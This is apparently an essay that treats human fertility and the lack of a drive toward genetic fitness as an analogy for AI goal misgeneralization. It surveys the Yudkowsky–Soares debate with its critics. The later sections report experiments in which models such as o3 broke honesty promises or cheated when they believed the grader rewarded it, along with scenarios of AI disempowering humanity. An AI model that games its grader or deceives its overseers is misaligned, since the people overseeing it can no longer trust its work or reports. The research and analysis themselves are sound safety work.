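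Having two children would maximize a couple's grandchildren only if having more greatly reduced how many children each of them went on to have. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* found that each extra sibling reduced the number of children a person had by 0.07. If an only child has 2.5 children on average, a couple with two children would expect 2 × 2.43 ≈ 4.9 grandchildren, and a couple with eight would expect 8 × 2.01 ≈ 16. The number of grandchildren would keep rising until the couple had 18 children.

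### Why prosperous parents stop at two

Kaplan and colleagues attribute small families to a change in the form wealth takes. Among hunter-gatherers, nearly all wealth was food. A woman who ate well ovulated more regularly, so extra food led to extra babies without anyone planning it. Land and money have no such effect on the body. People still want them, but can keep them or use them to buy a house or send a daughter to university instead of having more children.

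On this account, parents evolved to invest more in each child when skills brought large benefits, and modern economies reward education so highly that parents always have a reason to invest more. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder add that parents seem to copy the most prestigious people around them.

Education also delays parenthood. Kaplan and Lancaster report that among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school had an average of 2.77 children, high school graduates 2.22, women with a bachelor's degree 1.95 and women with a graduate degree 1.43. Kaplan and colleagues think many educated couples wanted two children but started too late. Low birth rates therefore understate how many children people want, though couples who want two are still far from wanting as many descendants as possible.

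### Children without their parents' DNA

Family size can't show whether parents care about genes or only about children, because children normally carry their parents' genes. Thought experiments can separate the two, such as Soares's question about moving one's children to silicon, described at the beginning. *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a less drastic change, in which a treatment replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The treatment prevents every illness, lengthens healthy life and leaves the personality unchanged.

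The supplement predicts that many parents would be thrilled if their children received the treatment, and that almost everyone would eventually use it once it was cheap and reliable. This seems plausible, but it is a prediction, not a survey result. The treatment would also bring an enormous health benefit, so a parent who cared slightly about genes might still accept it. A treatment that only removed the DNA would be a better test of a weak preference. Many parents might refuse it, though perhaps only because they saw no point in it.

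Alex Turner raises a different objection in the comments on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He asks whether fitness has to involve genomes, or whether any copied information about a person would count. In the ancestral environment, people could only pass on inherited information through DNA, so the history of selection can't show which definition is right. If the new machinery stored the same information and the child passed it on, a parent might say that nothing important had been lost. Soares accepts that evolution did not favor one definition over the other. But he thinks the example still works, because parents would not check which definition applied before deciding whether they still loved their children.

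Soares also mentions a possible reply to his other examples, which is that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, because selection would already have made it. Even if that is true, it is a claim about how well human desires served reproduction, and people could still have no interest in their genes. The reply is also doubtful in a modern city, where wanting four children instead of two would make a large difference to a person's fitness.

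Some behaviour suggests that people want children who are genetically their own. Couples go through repeated, expensive fertility treatment to have a child from their own eggs and sperm, and many turn to a donor or to adoption only when this fails. The genetic connection itself probably matters to some of them, though they may also want to experience pregnancy or see a family resemblance, and adoption can be slow and uncertain.

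Love for stepchildren is also less conclusive evidence than it looks. *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 1999) proposes a model in which a man's care for a child depends partly on how it affects his relationship with the mother. A stepfather who drives a boy to football every week may be doing it for the mother as well as for the boy.

### People who want many descendants

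Cannell says in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that he was about to have a planned child for reasons he could not fully explain. Other people describe a physical longing for a baby. The Finnish researcher Anna Rotkirch collected written accounts from women who had felt it, sometimes suddenly and against their own plans. This is good evidence that people can want a child directly, and not only sex. But they long for a baby to hold rather than for inclusive fitness. Most don't want twenty children, and they don't usually get the same feeling from the news that a cousin is pregnant.

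Some of the best evidence that people have wanted many descendants comes from rulers. Kaplan and Lancaster cite historical figures for royal harems of 4,000 to 16,000 women in India, China and the Aztec empire, although such numbers may be exaggerated. Among the Inca, the law set the size of a man's harem by his rank. A man can want many women for pleasure or display, but desire for sex alone does not explain why some courts, according to Kaplan and Lancaster, also controlled access to the women to increase their chances of conceiving.

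However, dynasties often put preserving the estate and the family name ahead of having more descendants. In medieval and early modern Europe, wealthy families concentrated their property on one heir and kept some of their other sons and daughters in monasteries and nunneries, as replacements in case the heir died. The parents had fewer grandchildren as a result. Someone who wanted to spread his genes would have been reluctant to leave a healthy daughter in a convent.

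Modern technology lets a man have hundreds of children without a harem. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a sperm donor who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating to new parents. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, said in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children through donation, citing a shortage of good donors as one reason. A direct desire for genetic fitness would lead to this many children, but so could a wish to help, vanity or enjoyment of the record. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that some people who seek many offspring want to beat the competition, and would compete to have children without DNA if everyone else were having them. It also allows that a handful may really care about their genes.

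Such people might become more sincere with practice. In the comments on Soares's essay, Alex Flint says that people who decide they are pursuing a single thing, such as money, often start to act more as if they were. Someone who read Hamilton at twenty and made fitness their life's purpose could likewise come to pursue it somewhat more.

People with a direct fitness goal are certainly rare. A healthy young man could have far more children by donating to sperm banks than through marriage, at almost no cost. If many men had such a goal, they would compete for places and pay to donate, but sperm banks pay the donors instead.

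### Does the size of the population count?

Cannell thinks the focus on individuals misses the main result. He measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes, and says humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence had made people stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out for that reason, and he knows of none.

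His critics reply that natural selection favours a gene because it becomes more common relative to the alternatives, not because it increases the total population. One critic imagines a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms everyone in the species, including the carriers.

Suppose women without the gene raise an average of 2.2 children when nobody carries it, and that this average falls steadily towards 1.8 as the gene spreads. Women with the gene always raise 5 per cent more children than women without it, so it keeps spreading. Once everyone has it, women raise 1.8 × 1.05 = 1.89 children, and a population that used to grow by 10 per cent per generation shrinks by more than 5 per cent. A gene with the opposite effects, which left its carriers with slightly fewer children than their neighbours but raised everyone's average as it spread, would disappear.

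Another commenter objects that a gene could then count as a success while driving its species to extinction. This can happen, because natural selection has no foresight. Cannell answers that a harmful gene may fail in the long run if it spreads too far, and that this favours groups with defences against such genes. His critics reply that selection between species is far weaker than selection within them.

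Population size is weak evidence of what people want. One commenter suggests comparing species by total body mass and notes that cattle then do better than humans, but this doesn't show that cattle want to spread their genes. Since 1950 the human population has grown from about 2.5 billion to more than 8 billion, while births per woman have fallen by more than half. The population grew because more children lived to become parents.

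Cannell has another argument that does not depend on total numbers. Some people consciously try to have many descendants, and the genes that make them this way could become more common if the older drives stopped producing enough children.

### What contraception exposes to selection

In 1700, one sister might have longed for children while the other was indifferent. If both married at 24 and slept with their husbands, each might still have had seven children. Selection could not favour the longing in that case because it made no difference to how many children they had. Two of their descendants today might have the same temperaments, but with contraception the one who longs for children might have three and the other none. If genes contribute to the difference in temperament, only the first woman passes hers on.

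People had ways to limit how many children they raised long before modern contraception. Cannell notes that people used some forms of contraception in ancient times, and couples could also marry late, abstain or abandon a baby. But modern contraception made the number of children depend much more on what people want.

If people now pursue reproduction more directly, genes should explain more of the variation in family size where couples control it. Consistent with this, heritability estimates for life-history traits in the Icelandic study were higher when fertility was low, although many other things changed in the same period.

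Estimates of the heritability of family size depend on the method. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015) compared the DNA of unrelated women in Britain and the Netherlands, and estimated that common genetic variants explained about 10 per cent of the variation in how many children they had. Twin studies usually give higher figures, partly because they also capture the effects of rare variants. Iain Mathieson and colleagues (2023) analysed data on more than 785,000 people and reported 43 regions of the genome associated with childlessness or number of children.

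Not all of these genes work through desire. Some affect the timing of puberty or menopause, and others affect endometriosis, a disease that can make it harder to conceive. Joseph Rodgers and colleagues (2001) came closer to measuring what people want by asking Danish twins at what age they had first tried to have a child. They found a stronger genetic influence on this age than on the number of children the twins had. But this age also depends on finding a partner and finishing education, so nobody has a precise figure for the heritability of wanting children.

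Even 10 per cent could matter eventually. Suppose equal numbers of women have zero, one, two and three children, an average of 1.5. Counted once for each child, the mothers of the next generation had an average of

(1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3) / 6 ≈ 2.33 children,

or 0.83 more than women in general. By the breeders' formula *R* = *h*²*S*, with *h*² = 0.1, fertility would rise by about 0.083 children per generation. It would return to 2.1 in a little over seven generations, or about 220 years. With a heritability of 0.2 it would take half as long.

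### Forecasts of a recovery

Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) made a more detailed forecast. The United Nations assumes that fertility in countries with small families will settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead assumed that children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children. In their forecast, people from large families make up a growing share of each generation, so fertility rises and the world's population grows larger than the United Nations expects.

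Such forecasts assume that whatever makes people have large families today will still do so in a century. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and now have fewer than one. That change took about two generations and was roughly thirty times as fast as the genetic change in the example above. A new technology or a shift in housing costs could cancel the effect of centuries of selection in a decade. The direction of selection can change too. According to Vining, more successful people tended to have more children if they became parents between 1935 and 1960, and fewer if they became parents before or after.

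People can also inherit a desire for large families through culture, without any genes for it. A child in a devout farming community, for example, might learn that a good life includes seven children. Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist (2014) modelled this kind of inheritance and found that it too makes fertility rise over time. But low fertility can persist in their model if new ways of life keep appearing and drawing people away from their parents' example.

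A community's growth therefore depends as much on how many children leave as on how many are born. A community whose couples raise five children each will grow if four stay, but will only just replace itself if two do. Samuel Arenberg and colleagues similarly showed in 2022 that inheritance from parents does not guarantee long-term growth. One commenter on Cannell's essay expects no community to be completely immune to outside influence, except perhaps one so strict that the wider world would not allow it.

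Migration complicates the forecasts further. When people move from a country with large families to one with small families, their daughters often have about as many children as other women there. National fertility may rise for a while and then fall again without any change in inherited desires. Migrants also bring different gene variants, so a local trend may not continue.

Selection may not act mainly on the desire for children. Roughly four in ten pregnancies in the United States are unintended, so a tendency to forget contraception could spread as well as a desire for children. Goodman and colleagues note that studies in both traditional and modern populations find selection for having a first child earlier, but a woman can start early because she met her husband at nineteen, not because she has a stronger desire for children.

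Even if the forecasts are right and nearly everyone longs for a large family in a thousand years, that longing might not be a desire for genetic fitness. A woman might have six children and be miserable if she could not. A doctor might offer to create embryos from her eggs and give them to couples in another country, where she would never meet the children or hear about them. By Hamilton's measure, each child would count as much as one she raised herself, and would take her far less time and effort. She might agree out of kindness to the couples, but it would not satisfy her longing, because she wants children she can bring up.

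## What the case shows about trained AI systems

Natural selection favoured people who left more copies of their genes, but the people it produced want children they can bring up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from this, most fully in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that selecting hard for an outcome need not produce a mind that wants it, so training an AI system for a goal need not give it that goal.

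AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains how the book connects evolution to AI training. A neural network has billions of connections, whose numerical strengths, called weights, start out random. Training changes each weight slightly, depending on whether it made the correct answer more or less likely, and repeats this billions of times. Developers can check whether the answers improve, but they can't tell from the weights how the system will behave in unfamiliar conditions, much as a geneticist would have trouble predicting a person's behaviour from their DNA.

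Training shapes what an AI system wants only through what the system does. Natural selection shaped the human taste for sweetness in the same indirect way, and people later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that an AI trained to win people's approval might drug them into expressing happiness if it had enough power.

### A modest claim and a stronger one

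In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks his critics to distinguish two claims. The first, which he hopes nobody disputes, is that people don't literally pursue inclusive genetic fitness and regularly sacrifice some of it for other things. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. He believes this too, but accepts that it is more debatable.

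Getting from evolution to a disaster takes several steps:

1. Training gives a system an aim that differs from the intended one.
2. The difference leads to very different actions once the system has options it lacked in training.
3. The system becomes powerful enough for those actions to affect everyone.
4. Nobody notices and corrects the problem in time.

The human case is good evidence that the first two can happen. It has much less bearing on the last two, which depend on how capable AI systems become and how closely people supervise them. Even for the first step, one example shows only that a mismatch is possible. How likely a mismatch is in AI depends partly on whether training has the same obstacles that kept a direct fitness goal out of human minds.

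### Which obstacles remain

Suppose developers take a language model, which has learned to predict human writing, and train it further to be kind to its users.

Trained AI systems also have to improve step by step, but this limits them less than it limits evolution. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the result and makes all the changes together, without waiting for chance mutations. It can also strengthen two parts that are useful only in combination, provided both already exist in a weak form. For example, if the benefit is the strength of a concept multiplied by the value attached to it, and both are zero, changing either one alone achieves nothing. If both are 0.1, raising either to 0.2 doubles the benefit from 0.01 to 0.02, so training will raise both. But gradient descent still works by modifying the existing model.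 If an old habit already earns a good score, there is little pressure to replace it with a more general aim, much as hunger persisted after planning evolved.

A missing concept is mostly not an obstacle for language models, because a model has processed a great deal of writing about kindness before anyone trains it to be kind. But as the puzzle about grandchildren showed, having a concept is not enough to make it a goal.

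Soares adds that human values are far more complex than fitness and so harder to pass on. In the comments on his essay, Alex Turner replies that complexity depends on the learner. People do acquire human values, so at least one kind of learning system forms them readily.

The obstacle Turner identified is that genes cannot access the concept, because they contain no information about where a brain will store what it learns. Gradient descent doesn't need that information, since it works backwards from the output through whichever weights contributed. But it may still strengthen the wrong concept. If a model comforts a grieving user and receives a high score, the answer may have come from a concept of the user's welfare or from a concept of what gets high scores, and training would strengthen whichever one produced it.

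Trained AI systems also face less severe limits on learning. Reproduction is a late and rare signal, but developers can score an answer within seconds and repeat the process millions of times. The difficulty returns when results take years to appear. Developers who want good long-term business advice can't wait five years to score each answer, so they might reward whatever impresses a reviewer today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of problem goal misspecification, meaning that the goal developers supply is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. In one experiment it cites, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

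An agent with limited planning ability may need a drive because it can't work out what serves its goal. This limit matters less as models improve, because a capable planner can pursue a goal directly, but that is reassuring only if the planner has the right goal.

### Genomes and lifetimes

Quintin Pope, who took Turner's side in the argument about genes and learned concepts, thinks people should stop using evolution as evidence about AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that two processes produced human minds. Selection changed genomes, and each genome built a brain that learned from its own reward signals. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. Death then erases everything the brain learned except what it passed on through culture.

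Evolution selected genes that built learning brains, whereas AI training normally changes the model directly, as experience changes a brain. Developers can also intervene when a model begins to learn the wrong thing, while selection could not correct a child's learning as it happened. Pope argues that to repeat what happened in evolution, developers would have to build a learner whose own training objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. He accepts that evolution did not make humans value genetic fitness, but thinks AI developers can learn almost nothing from that.

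Pope also objects to treating the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, because each person's learning is a separate training run with different data. A girl who grows up near an ice-cream shop learns to love ice cream because eating it is rewarding, not because she is misapplying an old lesson to a new situation.

Pope explains his disagreement with Soares using probability. He was discussing the sudden growth of human abilities, but the reasoning also applies to goals. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that optimisation in general tends to produce minds with the wrong goals. If the human outcome was certain under that idea and impossible otherwise, observing it should raise her confidence to 100 per cent. If it was certain either way because of how evolution works, her confidence should stay at 50 per cent. Even if the peculiarities of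 evolution alone had an 80 per cent chance of producing it, her confidence should rise only to about 56 per cent.

This is a strong objection to using the human case to estimate how often or how badly training will fail. It is a weaker objection to the modest claim, because the mismatch already existed in ancestral times, when people didn't want genetic fitness either.

Learning within a lifetime, which Pope considers more informative than evolution, also doesn't always make the learner want whatever the training process measures. Steven Byrnes points out that he doesn't want to take cocaine, although it would strongly activate his reward circuitry. He wants particular foods, places and people. These wants are at least fairly close to what his brain rewarded in the past, which is more encouraging than the gap between human desires and fitness. Pope likewise expects that training a model to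 do something in one situation will mainly make it do similar things in similar situations.

### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not what selection aims at. English peppered moths were mostly pale until soot blackened the trees. Dark moths then spread because they were harder for birds to see. After the air became cleaner, pale moths spread again. In each case, "fitness" describes how strongly selection favoured the colour that spread.

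On this view, selection favoured particular human traits, such as sexual desire, curiosity and love of one's children, and people still have them. People in the past also weighed children against other concerns. Sotala concludes that the human case may even be weak evidence for optimism. If people have kept caring about their children despite enormous changes in their lives, an AI trained consistently to care about people might keep doing so.

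One critic in the comments accepts that "evolution optimised for fitness" is loose shorthand, but thinks the argument works without it. Some drives leave open how to satisfy them, so they can produce completely different behaviour when knowledge and technology change. Curiosity once led people to taste unfamiliar plants and now leads them to launch rockets. Sotala replied that ancient people would have understood the motives behind such changes. Someone who had lost a child to disease would have cheered for the doctors who eliminated smallpox, even if their methods had seemed like magic. He thinks people would mostly be happy with the result if an AI's values generalised like that.

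Sotala describes selection more accurately than his opponents do, but developers usually care about the outcome of a learned behavior as well as the behavior itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin always placed in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It did what training had reinforced but failed at the task its designers intended.

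Turner's objection about DNA helps explain such failures. The agent's training was consistent with both "get the coin" and "go to that spot", just as the history of selection is consistent with more than one definition of fitness. Any amount of similar training would still have been consistent with both goals.

Soares does not find this ambiguity reassuring, because an AI might notice that human wishes also have several interpretations and still pursue something else. But developers have one advantage over evolution, which is that they can move the coin during training if they think to do so.

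### A designer who could be surprised

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute, Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed predictions. He replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. She gave them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar. After testing them in Africa, she left them alone until 2025. Ev corresponds to the programmers, and learning within a human lifetime corresponds to AI training.

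When Ev returns, she finds people who worry about the position of Jupiter, take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, and explore imaginary landscapes without leaving the house. In her tests, it had hardly mattered that they didn't explicitly desire fitness, because their drives led them to behave roughly as she wished. It mattered more as they gained the power to change their surroundings.

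Katja Grace, like Jacob Cannell, has argued that humanity has served evolution's supposed goal fairly well. Byrnes replies that whether Ev would be pleased depends on what she wanted, which his story deliberately leaves open. He argues that she would be surprised, even though she chose every drive herself, and that AI programmers may be surprised too.

Unlike Ev, however, who neglected her creations for 100,000 years, AI developers can test a system before release, examine its internal workings and supervise it in use. Byrnes doubts that testing alone can give much confidence, because a system that keeps learning will later have ideas and options that no test included. He thinks continuous supervision is a more important difference from Ev's situation.

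Byrnes also discusses an argument by Pope and Beren Millidge that good values should extend further than abilities do. People generally find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes anyone making one. A model that learned such preferences could apply them to inventions nobody has made yet. Byrnes accepts this if the model's desire to be helpful is robust, but he isn't confident that the desire would survive repeated changes in what the model knows and can do, and he ends up mostly pessimistic.

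### What trained models have acquired

Experimenters can put a trained system in situations where the intended aim and a proxy for it require different actions. The same kind of test would show whether a person cares directly about genetic fitness.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested agents in simulated environments on levels where a proxy goal conflicted with the true goal. The researchers never used the proxy goal in training, but they measured how well the agents achieved it. When agents did badly at the true goal, they tended to do well at the proxy, so they had not simply become incompetent. Unlike a language model, these agents did not start with human concepts, so their failures are better evidence about the limits of learning from examples that fit two goals.

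Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested language models that had the relevant concept. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading crews to voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work by rules that never mention price, or by choosing the cheapest crews. Before teaching a model the task, they trained it on documents describing dispatchers with one of these motives. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, trained on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) at this stage.

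The researchers then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the motives conflicted, it followed the motive described in the documents 90 per cent of the time when that motive was the charter and 92 per cent when it was profit. Describing a motive to a model in advance can therefore determine which motive it learns from ambiguous examples.

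The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent. In the reverse experiment, profit-seeking fell from 92 to 46 per cent. Although the first model's choices now rarely followed the charter, its answers in conversation still described and endorsed it about as often as before.

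The model had access to the concept, since it could state the rules, but the rules no longer controlled most of its decisions, much as a person can understand Hamilton's rule without wanting fitness. The experiment also gives some support to Pope, because 164 examples drastically changed the model's behaviour, whereas selection took thousands of generations to change a desire. A few examples could correct a bad motive as well as spoil a good one, if developers knew which to use.

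Examples also had limited influence on rules they did not illustrate. In another test, the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on choices that followed the charter but required only five of its seven clauses. It followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had not been given text about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent.

Baines and colleagues also found that the training method mattered. In a different Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 per cent after training on examples. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task, the increase was only 8 per cent. Most conditions had a single training run, and the main setting was simple and fictional. The researchers expect leading AI companies to have better methods than the public ones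 copied in the study.

In a third experiment, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a less obvious proxy, the judgement of the grader, which is the automated process that scores a model's work during training. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse.

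Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 trials per condition.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied. They also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86.

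These results support the idea that lacking a concept of inclusive genetic fitness was an obstacle in evolution. No ancestral human could represent the criterion for selection, but o3 can represent a grader, and it increasingly acted on its estimate of what the grader rewarded. In that respect, it was more like a creature that cares directly about its fitness than people are. But developers use the score only to measure whether a model's work is honest and useful, so a model that adopted the score as its goal could still fail to do the work they want.

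The experiment doesn't establish that o3 valued high scores for their own sake. OpenAI notes that a model may pursue a grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other objective, and the researchers' definition covers both. The versions without safety training may also differ from the product OpenAI released.

### From a different aim to a disaster

All three experiments support the modest claim, but none shows that a mismatch would be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares base that claim on what they expect a much more powerful system to do. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that an AI that valued friendliness as people value fitness would eventually invent something that was to friendliness what birth control is to reproduction. An AI that cared about humans only a little might keep a few of them on a small preserve and use the rest of the universe for something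 pointless. AI Frontiers reports the book's comparison with orangutans, whose forests people destroy without bearing them ill will.

Soares reasons that small differences between goals become large when someone pursues them to the extreme. Turner thinks this proves too much. He imagines a copy of himself whose only difference is that it also values coffee at 40 dollars a month, and asks whether the two would become seriously opposed if one gained enormous power.

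The effect of a difference between an AI's values and ours depends on the size of the difference and on whether extra resources matter less to the AI as it uses more of them. Suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight of 1 per cent and some other project 99 per cent. If each extra unit of resources is always worth as much as the last, the AI will put everything into the other project, and it would do the same if human welfare had a weight of 49 per cent. If the value of each project instead rises with the logarithm of the resources it receives, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last, the AI will give human welfare exactly 1 per cent of its resources, which might be plenty if it controlled a galaxy. Human desires often work in the second way, since a tenth meal is worth less than the first, but nobody knows whether an AI's would.

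Soares also describes a common reply to his pessimism, which is that an AI would have limited computing power and live among others who would treat it better if they could trust it. Similar pressures made people fair and cooperative, so they might do the same for AI. He calls this wishful thinking but leaves the argument for another time. The earlier example of the vengeful hunter suggests one weakness in the reply. His temper helped him because his neighbour could choose whether to steal. An AI powerful enough to ignore how people responded would gain much less from having motives they could trust.

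In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments and questions how closely the motives would have to match. His wider approach is to control both what AI systems want and what options they have, well enough for people to use their work safely. By that standard, the comparison with evolution would have to show that a trained mind with somewhat different desires becomes dangerous even when people limit what it can do, but evolution never imposed such limits.

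A sheepdog is a closer comparison in this respect. It herds because breeders modified an old hunting drive, and it probably doesn't care about the farmer's income from wool. The farmer still gets useful work from it because he trains it, watches it and pens it in at night. But he is also much smarter than the dog, and developers may not keep that advantage over their AI systems.
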